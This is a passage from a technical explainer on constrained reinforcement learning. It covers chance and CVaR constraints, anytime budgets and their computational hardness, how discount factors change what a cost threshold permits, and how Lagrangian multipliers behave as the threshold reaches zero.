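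A chance constraint doesn't measure how far an episode exceeds the budget. A policy that costs 50 in 4% of episodes and nothing in the rest passes the 5% test, but it fails the CVaR test because its worst 10% of episodes cost 20 on average. Jung and colleagues point out that CVaR is stricter when both tests use the same percentage, because the average cost of the worst episodes can't be less than the lowest cost among them. With different percentages, the chance constraint can be stricter. A policy that costs 4 in 6% of episodes and nothing in the rest fails the 5% test, but it passes the CVaR test because its worst 10% of episodes cost 2.4 on average.

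Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer setting premiums would want CVaR, because it cares how large a loss is, and that a company building self-driving cars would want to limit the probability of an accident. The argument for the car company is strongest if all accidents are about equally bad. If some are far worse, a limit on probability alone restricts the worst ones no more than the rest.

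### Turning a chance constraint into an expected cost

Wachi and colleagues describe the joint chance constraint as quite challenging to solve directly, so most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. A common approximation relies on the inequality from the previous section, known as the union bound:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }t\big]\;\le\;\sum_{t}\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}})\Big].$$

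The designer limits the right-hand side, an ordinary undiscounted expected cost, instead of the left. This conservative approximation accepts only policies that meet the chance constraint, but it may reject some that do.

The union bound is more conservative when unsafe steps cluster in the same episodes. Suppose the designer wants at most 5% of episodes to be unsafe, and an episode has 100 steps, each with the same independent probability of being unsafe. The union bound allows a probability of 0.05% per step, close to the exact limit of about 0.0513%. But if every unsafe episode contains ten unsafe steps, the union bound allows only 0.5% of episodes to be unsafe, which can rule out higher-reward policies that would have met the 5% limit.

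An exact alternative is to assign a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step and 0 to later ones, so that the expected cost equals the probability that the episode is unsafe. The agent's state must then also record whether it has already been unsafe. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses an enlarged state to recast a joint chance constraint as an ordinary CMDP, which dynamic programming can solve. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, and it doesn't apply to the original form because the constraint there depends on the whole trajectory.

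### What papers mean by "hard"

In general optimisation, a hard constraint is any condition that a solution must satisfy, while a soft constraint is a preference expressed as a penalty in the objective. J_c(π) ≤ 3 is a hard constraint in this sense, even though it allows violations. An algorithm that "enforces hard constraints" may therefore limit only an average.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, use "hard" and "soft" differently. They call a constraint soft if it holds in expectation or with high probability, and they want a stronger constraint that holds almost surely within each episode. In this usage, a budget of 3 is hard if no episode's cost may exceed it and soft if it limits only the mean cost.

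A constraint that holds "within each episode" can still be interpreted in different ways. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) describes a model by Chen and colleagues in which an episode stops when the agent exceeds its budget. The agent keeps the reward it has already earned, so it has an incentive to take risky actions. If the budget is a tank of fuel, stopping the episode when the tank is empty limits how much fuel the car uses but leaves the car stranded. McMahan and Zhu want a policy that never exceeds the budget.

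A budget can also cover the whole learning process. Chen and colleagues contrast their setting with earlier work by Brantley and others, which places a hard limit on the total cost of all K training episodes. With 1,000 episodes and a total budget of 3,000, one episode could use 2,000 as long as the other 999 together used no more than 1,000. The limit applies to actual rather than expected costs, but individual episodes have no separate limits.

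Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, instead limit the cost of each step to a known constant. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and the constant can be above zero. The limit applies from the first training episode, not only to the finished policy. An action is unsafe if there is any chance that the resulting transition will exceed the limit. The paper assumes that the algorithm starts with a known set of safe behaviour and knows which states can follow each action, but not how likely they are. Without known safe behaviour, the agent couldn't avoid unsafe actions in its first episode.

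A per-step limit can allow a large total cost. If the limit is 0.1, an agent can accumulate a cost of 100 over a 1,000-step episode. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) separates cumulative constraints, such as limits on energy consumption, from instantaneous ones, such as avoiding damage, for this reason.

### Budgets that apply at every moment

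McMahan and Zhu study what they call an anytime constraint. With costs c_1, c_2 and so on, a budget B and a horizon of H steps, it requires

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\text{ for every }k\le H\Big]=1.$$

Their example is a car whose cost is the fuel it burns and whose budget is the size of its tank. Refuelling has a negative cost. A limit on the final total would let the car run out of fuel as long as it filled up later, while an anytime constraint rules this out. If costs can't be negative, the running total never falls, so an anytime constraint is the same as a limit on the undiscounted total of every episode.

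A policy that ignores its past costs can perform arbitrarily badly under such a constraint, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Suppose the budget is 1 and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can do nothing or take an action that costs 1 and earns a reward of 100. An agent that doesn't remember the first cost must do nothing, because acting would exceed the budget half the time. An agent that remembers can act whenever the first step cost 0, for an average reward of 50.

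However, the agent does not need to randomise. McMahan and Zhu prove that for any randomised policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much reward without a higher cumulative cost at any time. Under a limit on expected cost, the agent may need to randomise, as in the hospital robot example.

A small change to an every-episode budget can also have a large effect. If the only action that earns reward has a cost of 3, lowering the budget from 3 to 2.99 eliminates all of the reward. Under a limit on expected cost, the agent could still take the action, only slightly less often. A designer who isn't sure what budget to set therefore risks losing more reward from a small error when the budget applies to every episode.

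### How difficult each version is to solve

When the environment is known and has finitely many states and actions, the linear program solves the expected-cost problem in polynomial time. Repeatedly deleting unsafe actions solves the zero-threshold problem in polynomial time too, but the problem is harder when each episode has a positive budget.

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under one anytime constraint is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even with one state, two actions, and costs and rewards that are known nonnegative integers. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item. The reward is the item's value, the cost is its weight, and the budget is the bag's capacity. With two or more constraints, finding any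 policy that satisfies them is NP-hard, and so is finding one that also comes close to the best reward.

These are worst cases, and they depend on costs that produce many different running totals. McMahan and Zhu give an exact polynomial-time algorithm for when the number of constraints is fixed and the number of digits in each cost grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. With a budget of three collisions, for example, the agent only has to distinguish running totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

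For finer costs, the method rounds the running total. The resulting policy earns at least the best reward possible under the budget B, but its total cost may exceed B by up to a small allowance α. The method takes polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the largest cost is not too large. A designer can stay strictly within B by running the method with the budget B − α, but the policy is then guaranteed only the best reward possible under that smaller budget, and that reward may be much lower.

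In tests on random knapsack-like problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. Rounding took about two seconds for 100 steps when the policy could exceed its budget by 10%. Even in the worst trials, the strict version earned nearly as much reward as the rounded one, so the possible collapse in reward didn't occur in these problems.

The algorithm in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives up a little reward instead of exceeding the cost limit. For a single limit on the expected, every-episode or anytime cost, it finds a deterministic policy that stays within the limit and comes as close as desired to the best reward. It runs in polynomial time, though a closer approximation takes longer. According to the paper, chance constraints and combinations of two or more constraints provably have no such approximation.

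McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, covers those cases by allowing the limits to slip. For finite problems with a fixed number of constraints and costs that are at most polynomially large, the algorithm either correctly reports that no policy meets the constraints or returns one with at least the best possible reward. What slips depends on the constraint:

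| Original requirement | What the approximation guarantees |
|---|---|
| Expected cost at most B | Expected cost at most B + α |
| Every episode costs at most B | Every episode costs at most B + α |
| At most a share δ of episodes cost more than B | At most a share δ + α of episodes cost more than B + α |

For example, with a budget of 3, a 5% limit and α = 0.01, up to 6% of episodes may cost more than 3.01. If costs are whole numbers, the slip in an every-episode budget can be harmless, because an episode that costs at most 3.5 must then cost at most 3, but whole-number costs never make the slip in a probability harmless.

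A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to be practical. The running-time bound grows with the sixth power of the number of states for one constraint and the tenth power for two, so doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 64 or 1,024. Chance constraints require more states, because each state must also record the cost so far. McMahan proves that some dependence on the number of constraints is unavoidable. If the number of constraints grows as a power of the problem's size, even finding a policy that almost meets them is NP-hard.

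Problems with limits on expected cost can also be hard to solve if the limits apply from several states. The usual constraint limits only the average over the starting states. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) limits the expected cost from particular states onwards. It proves that, for any fixed discount factor between 0 and 1, even approximating the best stationary policy to within certain constant margins is NP-hard.

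An agent that has to learn how its environment behaves needs samples as well as computation. Lu and Yi show that a chance constraint need not require many more samples than an unconstrained problem. They assume that each action can lead to only a limited number of next states, that the agent can sample the outcome of any action in any state, and that a planner can solve the constrained problem for the estimated model. Under these assumptions, the number of samples needed for accurate rewards grows as it does in an unconstrained problem. Ensuring that the policy meets the chance constraint takes an additional number of samples proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the safety margin of the policy used for comparison. Halving the margin from two percentage points to one therefore quadruples this additional number. Lu and Yi don't show that the planner can run in polynomial time.

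## How does the discount factor change what a threshold permits in an episode?

Discounting makes a violation count for less the later it happens. If each violation costs 1, a violation at step t adds γ_c^t to the discounted cost. With γ_c = 0.99, a violation at the first step (t = 0) adds 1, one at step 100 adds 0.37 and one at step 500 adds 0.0066. A positive threshold can therefore permit very different numbers of violations, depending on when they happen.

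### Late violations cost little

Without discounting, a threshold of ε = 0.01 means that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. With γ_c = 0.99, a policy can commit a violation at step 459 of every episode and still meet the threshold, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. If it waits longer, it can commit many more, such as one at each of the last 119 steps of a 1,000-step episode. If the process never ends, it can commit one at every step from 917 onwards.

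Discounting can also give an agent a reason to postpone a cost. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) describes an agent that must reach a target state with probability one at the lowest discounted cost. Waiting is free, but moving to the target has a cost. If the agent moves with a small probability at each step, it is certain to arrive eventually. Lowering that probability delays the cost and reduces its weight, but at zero the agent never arrives. Every acceptable policy is worse than another that waits longer, so no best policy exists. The paper adds that the same happens if waiting has a small cost and discounting is steep enough.

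### Discounting as a chance of stopping

These weights are exactly right if the process can stop at random. A robot that breaks down for good with probability 1 − γ_c after each step reaches step t with probability γ_c^t, so its expected number of violations before it breaks down equals the discounted cost of the same policy in a process that never stops. With γ_c = 0.99, the robot lasts 100 steps on average. Even if a violation always occurs at step 459, it affects only about 1% of robots, because the rest have already broken down.

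Feinberg and Shwartz's handbook chapter *Mixed Criteria* gives this kind of random lifetime as one reason to discount. Others include interest rates and, in communication networks, the rough principle that future events matter less than immediate ones.

These reasons often don't apply to safety. A collision at the end of a hospital robot's shift injures a patient as badly as one at the start. If every shift lasts 1,000 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 weights the last step as if only one shift in 23,000 got that far.

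### The chance of a violation by a given step

A discounted threshold still limits violations early in an episode. Suppose each step costs either 0 or 1. An episode with a violation at or before step H has a discounted cost of at least γ_c^H, because no earlier step has a smaller weight. Markov's inequality with k = γ_c^H then gives

$$P(\text{any violation by step }H)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma_c^{\,H}}.$$

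For ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

| Step H | Bound with γ_c = 0.99 | Bound with γ_c = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 56% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | no information | 2.7% |

With γ_c = 0.99, the bound exceeds 100% from step 459 onwards. No general formula can give a tighter bound, because a policy whose only possible violation is at step H, with probability ε/γ_c^H, meets the threshold exactly.

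A designer who wants the chance of a violation by step H to be at most δ can set ε = δγ_c^H. For a 1% chance over 1,000 steps, this gives a threshold of 0.0037 with γ_c = 0.999, but about 0.0000004 with γ_c = 0.99. The smaller threshold would be hard to check by experiment. It would also be needlessly strict at the start of an episode, allowing a violation there in fewer than one episode in two million.

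Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, replace a limit on probability with a limit on expected discounted cost. They train a policy for treating sepsis from hospital records. Because the records contain little information about unusual treatments, they want the policy to stay within the situations that the records cover, up to step H, with a probability of more than 1 − β. They assign a cost of 1 to each step outside those situations and limit the expected discounted cost over an infinite horizon to β.

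Compared with the expected number of such steps up to step H, this discounted cost gives those steps too little weight, which makes the limit too lenient, but it also includes steps after H, which makes the limit stricter. Yan and colleagues argue that the later steps more than make up for the lost weight if γ_c is close enough to 1, and they recommend a modest H. Their argument depends on the policy continuing to leave the covered situations after step H. If a policy leaves them only at step H, the limit allows it to do so with probability at most β/γ_c^H. With H = 20 and γ_c = 0.99, that is 22% more than β. Lowering the limit to βγ_c^H would reduce the allowed probability to β.

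### Zero thresholds and learned estimates

If ε = 0, discounting doesn't change which policies are feasible, as long as γ_c > 0, because even a very late violation has a positive weight. Some methods that plan safe routes to a goal similarly rely on the discounted value of a route being positive exactly when the agent arrives safely. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for deterministic systems.

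A learning algorithm has only an estimate of the cost. With γ_c = 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur at step 900 adds about 0.0001 to the discounted cost of the episode. If the estimate has an error of 0.01, the algorithm can't distinguish a policy with this violation from one that is completely safe. The same violation adds 0.90 to the discounted cost measured from ten steps before it happens, which is easy to detect. An algorithm that estimates costs only from the start of an episode can therefore miss late violations that it would detect if it also estimated costs from later states.

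Deterring a late violation can also require a very large penalty. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates a Lagrange multiplier large enough that reducing cost outweighs any possible gain in reward. The multiplier grows in proportion to 1/γ^T for a violation at step T. If γ = 0.99, each step's reward is at most 1, and the violation is certain and has a cost of 1, the formula gives about 270 for a violation at step 100 and about 850,000 for one at step 900. These figures are for the worst case, in which avoiding the violation means giving up all reward. A smaller multiplier is enough when avoiding it means giving up less.

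### Converting a limit on the whole episode

A designer may find it easier to say how many violations an episode may contain than to choose a discounted threshold. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, convert one into the other. They assume that violations cost 1 each and are spread evenly over an episode of N steps. If d_rate is the permitted share of steps with a violation, each step contributes d_rate times its weight:

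$$d=d_{\text{rate}}\,(1+\gamma_c+\dots+\gamma_c^{\,N-1})=\frac{d_{\text{rate}}\,(1-\gamma_c^{\,N})}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

In the experiments, at most 10% of an episode's 1,000 steps may be dangerous, and γ_c is 0.99. The term γ_c^N is small enough to ignore, so the discounted threshold is 0.1/0.01 = 10.

For a limit of 25 violations in 1,000 steps, d_rate is 0.025 and the discounted threshold is about 2.5. The two limits agree when violations are spread evenly, but they can disagree badly when violations cluster:

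| When the violations happen | Number of violations | Discounted cost | Episode limit of 25 | Discounted limit of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 25 | 2.5 | met | met |
| First 2 steps | 2 | 1.99 | met | met |
| First 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 | met | exceeded |
| Last 633 steps | 633 | just under 2.5 | exceeded | met |

The discounted limit allows at most 2 violations if they occur at the start of an episode, but 633 if they occur at the end. An agent that commits 25 violations in the first 25 steps meets the episode limit but incurs almost nine times the permitted discounted cost.

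One way to limit late clusters is to apply the discounted limit from later states as well. Ma and colleagues require the expected discounted cost from each starting state to be within the limit, wherever some policy can achieve this. During training, they draw these states from the agent's stored experience, which can include states from late in an episode.

If the limit held at every state the agent reached, it would also restrict the episode's total. Let V_t be the expected discounted cost from step t to the end of the episode. The expected cost at step t alone is V_t − γ_c V_{t+1}, and adding this up over 1,000 steps gives

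$$V_0+(1-\gamma_c)\,(V_1+V_2+\dots+V_{999}).$$

If no V_t exceeds 2.5, the total is at most 2.5 + 0.01 × 999 × 2.5, or about 27.5 violations, slightly above the intended 25 but far below 633.

*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows separate limits for different segments of an episode and restarts discounting at the beginning of each segment. If a designer divides 1,000 steps into ten equal segments and γ_c is 0.99, every violation has a weight of at least about 0.37.

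### Discounted training and undiscounted evaluation

Researchers often train an agent with discounted costs and then judge it by undiscounted ones. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use simulated robot tasks with up to 1,000 steps per episode and a cost limit of 25. They train programs to predict discounted costs, then evaluate them using undiscounted totals from complete episodes. They warn that the risk measures used in training and evaluation are related but not interchangeable.

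Lim and Yoo (2026) state in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost. Suppose a designer wants to allow at most 25 violations per episode, but a programmer forgets to convert the limit and compares the discounted cost with 25. With γ_c = 0.99, a policy that spreads 250 violations evenly over 1,000 steps would pass.

Some algorithms avoid the conversion by using both undiscounted and discounted costs. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with a standard algorithm that adjusts its Lagrange multiplier according to the total cost of completed episodes. The multiplier rises if those totals exceed the limit of 25. The limit and the totals are both undiscounted, so they can be compared directly. The algorithm penalises each action by the multiplier times the action's discounted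 cost, as predicted by a separate neural network, the cost critic.

The algorithm can still penalize the wrong actions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and costs of 0 or 1, an action at step 0 that makes a violation at step 500 inevitable raises the critic's prediction by only 0.0066. The algorithm may have to raise the multiplier a lot to discourage that action, which also increases the penalty for minor violations that the threshold permits. The critic's predictions can also be impossible. The true value must lie between 0 and 100, but the paper reports that an unrestricted critic fell to about −800 and the agent's reward collapsed. Preventing the critic from predicting negative costs fixed the problem.

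Raising γ_c towards 1 reduces the mismatch but makes learning harder. Zhang and Ross (2021) discuss the same problem for rewards in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*. In theory, a policy that is optimal with a discount factor very close to 1 also has the best long-run average reward, but they report that leading algorithms typically break down when the discount factor gets too close to 1. They instead train the agent directly on its average reward per step.

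A designer could limit average cost in the same way, for example to 0.025 per step, and late violations would then count as much as early ones. But a limit on the average can't enforce a hard constraint in a process that never ends, because any finite number of violations has a long-run average of zero. Even a limit of zero would permit a million collisions, as long as they eventually stopped.

Another approach is to estimate the undiscounted total during training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the expected sum of costs over a finite trajectory and estimates that sum on separate evaluation trajectories. Estimating the total is harder when an algorithm runs many simulations in parallel and updates the policy after only a few steps of each. An episode may then span many updates, so its total cost reflects the behaviour of several policies.

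Lim and Yoo solve this by starting groups of simulations at different points in the episode. For a 1,000-step episode, 100 groups of ten steps each could cover the whole episode. The sum of the groups' average costs estimates the episode's total cost under the current policy. The method can weight each step by its position in the episode or, with γ = 1, count all steps equally.

The estimate is still biased because earlier policies determined the states in which the groups begin. Lim and Yoo therefore add to the estimate one safety margin for this bias and another for sampling error, and they require the total to stay within the limit. If the margin for bias is large enough, the policy's true expected cost is within the limit with at least the chosen probability.

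### Finite episodes and time-dependent policies

When every episode has a maximum length, a designer can set γ_c = 1 and avoid these conversions. Lim and Yoo explicitly allow this. An episode of H steps can contain at most H violations, so the total is finite, and a limit of 25 permits 25 violations no matter when they occur.

In a finite episode, the best action can also depend on how much time is left. Suppose a warehouse robot with a dirty sensor has a 1% chance of a collision at every step. It can stop work for one step to clean the sensor, which removes the risk for the rest of the episode. With 500 steps left, cleaning prevents five expected collisions. With two steps left, it prevents only 0.02. The robot may therefore need to act differently in the same state at different times, which a stationary policy can't do. In an endless discounted process, the future from a given state looks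 the same whenever the robot reaches it, so a stationary policy is enough if reward and cost share a discount factor.

In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) design an algorithm for finite episodes that uses undiscounted sums of reward and cost and a separate policy for each step. They argue that algorithms built for infinite-horizon discounted problems can perform poorly in finite episodes because they prioritize satisfying constraints in the short term over the goals of the whole episode.

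The optimal policy in a finite episode doesn't have to be time-dependent, although they write that it always is. If the hospital robot makes ten trips and may go through the ward twice on average, choosing the ward with probability 0.2 on every trip is optimal. When timing does matter, a designer can add the step number to the state instead of training a separate policy for each step. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, because a policy that receives the step number can act differently at each step.

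### Different discount factors for reward and cost

Reward and cost can have different discount factors. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines one for reward and another for its constraint. Ma and colleagues also define two, but set both to 0.99 in their experiments. Feinberg and Shwartz give reasons from outside safety for using several discount factors. In manufacturing, for example, production costs may fall as workers gain experience, while component prices fall at an unrelated rate.

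The hospital robot shows what changes. A trip through the ward earns 4 more than a trip through the basement and has a cost of 1, and the discounted cost limit is 2. If both discount factors are 0.9, the extra reward and the cost shrink together, so the timing of the ward trips doesn't affect the best possible reward. All of these policies have a discounted cost of 2 and a discounted reward of 68:

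- The robot takes the ward with probability 0.2 on every trip.
- It takes the ward on the first two trips and with probability 0.12 on the third, then always uses the basement.
- It uses the basement for the first 15 trips, takes the ward with probability 0.71 on the 16th, and then takes the ward on every trip forever.

If the reward discount factor rises to 0.95 while the cost discount factor stays at 0.9, costs shrink faster than rewards. Late trips through the ward then give more reward per unit of permitted cost, so the best policy becomes waiting and then using the ward forever, which earns a discounted reward of about 157. Taking the ward on one trip in five earns only 136, the most any stationary policy can earn within the limit.

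If the factors are reversed, with 0.9 for reward and 0.95 for cost, the robot does best by using its allowance immediately. It goes through the ward on the first two trips and with probability 0.06 on the third, then uses the basement on every later trip. The same threshold of 2 leads to about two disturbances here and an unlimited number with the original factors.

*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that policies of this form are always sufficient in its setting. If any policy is feasible, some optimal policy eventually becomes stationary and stops randomising. Before then, it may randomise, but this adds no more extra actions than there are constraints. The hospital robot has one constraint and randomises on one trip. The result was new even for a single discount factor, where the usual stationary policy may have to randomise forever.

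Different discount factors also complicate algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier. As Wachi and colleagues point out, equal factors allow an algorithm to combine reward and cost into a single value function. With different factors, the combined objective is

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma_r^{\,t}\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\Big(\frac{\gamma_c}{\gamma_r}\Big)^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big].$$

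The effective penalty for a violation is now λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t, which changes at every step. With γ_r = 0.95 and γ_c = 0.9, the hospital robot's multiplier λ is about 9. The penalty for a ward trip starts at 9 and falls to 4, the value of the extra reward, on the 16th trip. On every later trip, the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

A stationary policy can't adjust when the weight of cost relative to reward changes over time. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that when an objective adds up rewards with different discount factors, every stationary policy may fall short of the best result by at least some fixed amount, even with finitely many states and actions. Feinberg and Shwartz explain that adding time to the state turns such a problem into an ordinary discounted one. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives a practical algorithm for minimising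 one discounted cost while limiting another with a different discount factor.

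## What happens to constrained learning algorithms as the threshold reaches zero?

In a finite CMDP, lowering the threshold from a tiny positive number to zero barely changes the best achievable reward, but it can change a learning algorithm's behaviour much more. Many algorithms depend on policies whose expected cost is below the threshold, and no such policy exists when the threshold is zero, because expected cost cannot be negative.

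### How the Lagrangian method works

The most common approach puts a price λ on cost and adjusts the price during training. For a given λ, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\varepsilon\big).$$

The algorithm alternates between two updates. It first changes the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c, since the remaining term λε is the same for every policy. It then changes the price, with a step size η:

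$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-\varepsilon)\}.$$

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as gradient ascent on the policy followed by gradient descent on λ, which rises when the cost exceeds the threshold and falls when the cost is below it.

In the detour example, the detour gives a reward of 6 at no cost, while the shortcut gives 10 and has an expected cost of 0.1. With cost weighted by λ, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers it when λ is below 40. Suppose ε = 0.05, η = 100 and λ starts at 2. Each update with the shortcut raises λ by 100 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 5, until it goes from 37 to 42. The agent then switches to the detour, whose cost is 0.05 below the threshold, so λ drops back to 37 and the agent returns to the shortcut. This cycle repeats forever. The best policy for this threshold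 is a fifty-fifty mixture of the two.

Some algorithms therefore return a mixture of policies. For example, the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) averages all the policies it computes. Programs that train neural networks usually keep only the latest policy, so the cycling is a problem for them. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) compares the λ update to integral control, an engineering method that corrects a system according to its accumulated past error. Integral control tends to overshoot, and in the paper's experiments cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The paper's method damps the oscillation by also making λ respond to the current cost and its rate of change.

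### A multiplier that cannot fall

Let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at price λ. The dual problem is to find the price that makes D(λ) as small as possible. In the detour example,

$$D(\lambda)=\begin{cases}10-\lambda\,(0.1-\varepsilon)&\text{if }\lambda\le 40,\\ 6+\lambda\varepsilon&\text{if }\lambda\ge 40.\end{cases}$$

For any ε strictly between 0 and 0.1, D falls until λ = 40 and then rises, so λ = 40 is the only solution to the dual problem. At ε = 0, D stays at its minimum of 6 once λ reaches 40, so every λ of 40 or more is a solution.

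Setting ε = 0 also changes the update rule to λ ← λ + ηJ_c. Since J_c can't be negative, λ can't fall. Starting again from 2 with η = 100, λ rises to 12, 22, 32 and 42. The agent then switches to the detour, which has zero cost, so λ stays at 42. In this ideal case the method works better than it did at ε = 0.05, because it settles on the best policy instead of cycling.

With a threshold of zero, λ keeps rising for as long as the policy has any expected cost. Agents in training usually keep some randomness in order to explore. If this agent always takes the shortcut at least 1% of the time, its expected cost is at least 0.001, and λ rises by at least 0.1 at every update, or at least 1,000 over 10,000 updates. At ε = 0.05 the same exploration would be harmless, because a cost of 0.001 is well below the threshold.

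At a zero threshold, λ is its starting value plus η times the sum of the expected costs so far, so it stays bounded only if that sum converges. The sum converges if the probability of the shortcut halves at every update, but it grows without limit if the probability is 1/k at the k-th update, even though that probability also shrinks to zero.

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also observes that λ keeps increasing as long as the agent fails to satisfy the constraint. According to *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), this destabilises training because the gradient used to update the policy grows in proportion to λ. The 2023 paper mentions dividing the whole Lagrangian by 1 + λ as a remedy. This keeps the updates bounded, but at λ = 1,000 it leaves the reward with a weight of about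 0.001, so the agent learns very little about its task. Both papers instead use the epigraph form, which replaces the multiplier with a target for task performance. The target is added to the objective rather than multiplied by it, so a large target doesn't increase the gradient.

Wagner and colleagues argue that if the multiplier can only increase, the result depends heavily on its starting value. A low starting value can permit unsafe behaviour, and a high one can make the agent permanently overcautious. A high value alone need not cause overcaution. In the detour example, starting at λ = 1,000 does no harm, because every λ above 40 leads to the same policy. It does harm if the agent's estimates are wrong. Suppose the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 2, and it mistakenly believes that the detour leads to a collision 0.5% of the time. At λ = 50, this error lowers the detour's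 value from 6 to 5.75, and the agent still takes it. At λ = 1,000, the value drops to 1 and the agent stays at home. With a positive threshold, λ would then fall until the agent tried the detour, but with a threshold of zero, λ can't fall.

### A finite penalty is enough

A multiplier that climbs forever can suggest that a hard constraint needs an infinite penalty. In a finite CMDP it does not, as long as some policy has zero cost. The linear program for the CMDP then has an optimal solution, and by the duality theorem for linear programs so does its dual, which supplies a finite multiplier λ*. If V₀ is the best return of any zero-cost policy, duality also guarantees that J_r(π) − λ*J_c(π) ≤ V₀ for every policy π. For any penalty λ larger than λ*, it follows that

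$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)\;\le\;V_0-(\lambda-\lambda^*)\,J_c(\pi).$$

Any policy with positive cost therefore scores less than V₀, the score of the best zero-cost policy. So every policy that maximises the penalised reward has zero cost and earns the best reward possible without violations. In the detour example, λ* is 40. Any larger penalty works, but at exactly 40 the shortcut and the detour tie.

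The penalty here is proportional to the expected cost, however small that cost is. The smooth penalties that need an infinite coefficient instead flatten out as the excess cost approaches zero, so they barely penalize a very small excess.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for deterministic systems, including some with continuous states. A penalty is subtracted from the reward when the system reaches a failure state, such as a crash. Other states make failure unavoidable, for example when a robot has driven off a shelf but not yet hit the floor. If failure always follows such states within a fixed time T_f, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure whenever it can and earns the highest reward possible without failing.

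The penalty in Massiani and colleagues' formula can be very large, like the multiplier for late violations, because discounting introduces a factor of 1/γ^{T_f}. They therefore advise designers to penalise the earlier of two linked failures. For the robot on the shelf, this means penalising it at the edge instead of at the floor.

The penalty needed also depends on the reward function. In one example, a simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. Any positive penalty is enough if the satellite earns a reward of 1 only at its exact target position and speed. But if it earns the reward anywhere near the target position, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because it must outweigh the rewards the satellite can collect while moving too fast to avoid failure.

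Massiani and colleagues also show that a penalty alone works poorly for a positive threshold. As with the hospital robot, the right penalty makes safe and risky actions equally attractive, so some optimal policies exceed the threshold and others are needlessly cautious. A fixed penalty therefore works better for a hard constraint than for a soft one, if the algorithm can optimise exactly.

With infinitely many actions, no finite penalty may be large enough. In the earlier example, the agent has infinitely many shortcuts, each with a return of 10, and the nth leads to a collision with probability 1/n. Whatever the penalty λ, any shortcut with n above λ/4 is still worth more than the detour's 6. Massiani and colleagues also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. Lowering the network's estimate for a dangerous state can also change its estimates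 for safe states, which their proof doesn't allow for.

### No policy has a safety margin

Slater's condition requires a strictly feasible policy, one whose expected cost is below the threshold by a positive margin. With nonnegative costs and ε = 0, there isn't one. The largest margin that any policy achieves, the Slater constant, is

$$\zeta=\varepsilon-\min_\pi J_c(\pi).$$

It can't exceed ε, so it shrinks to zero with the threshold.

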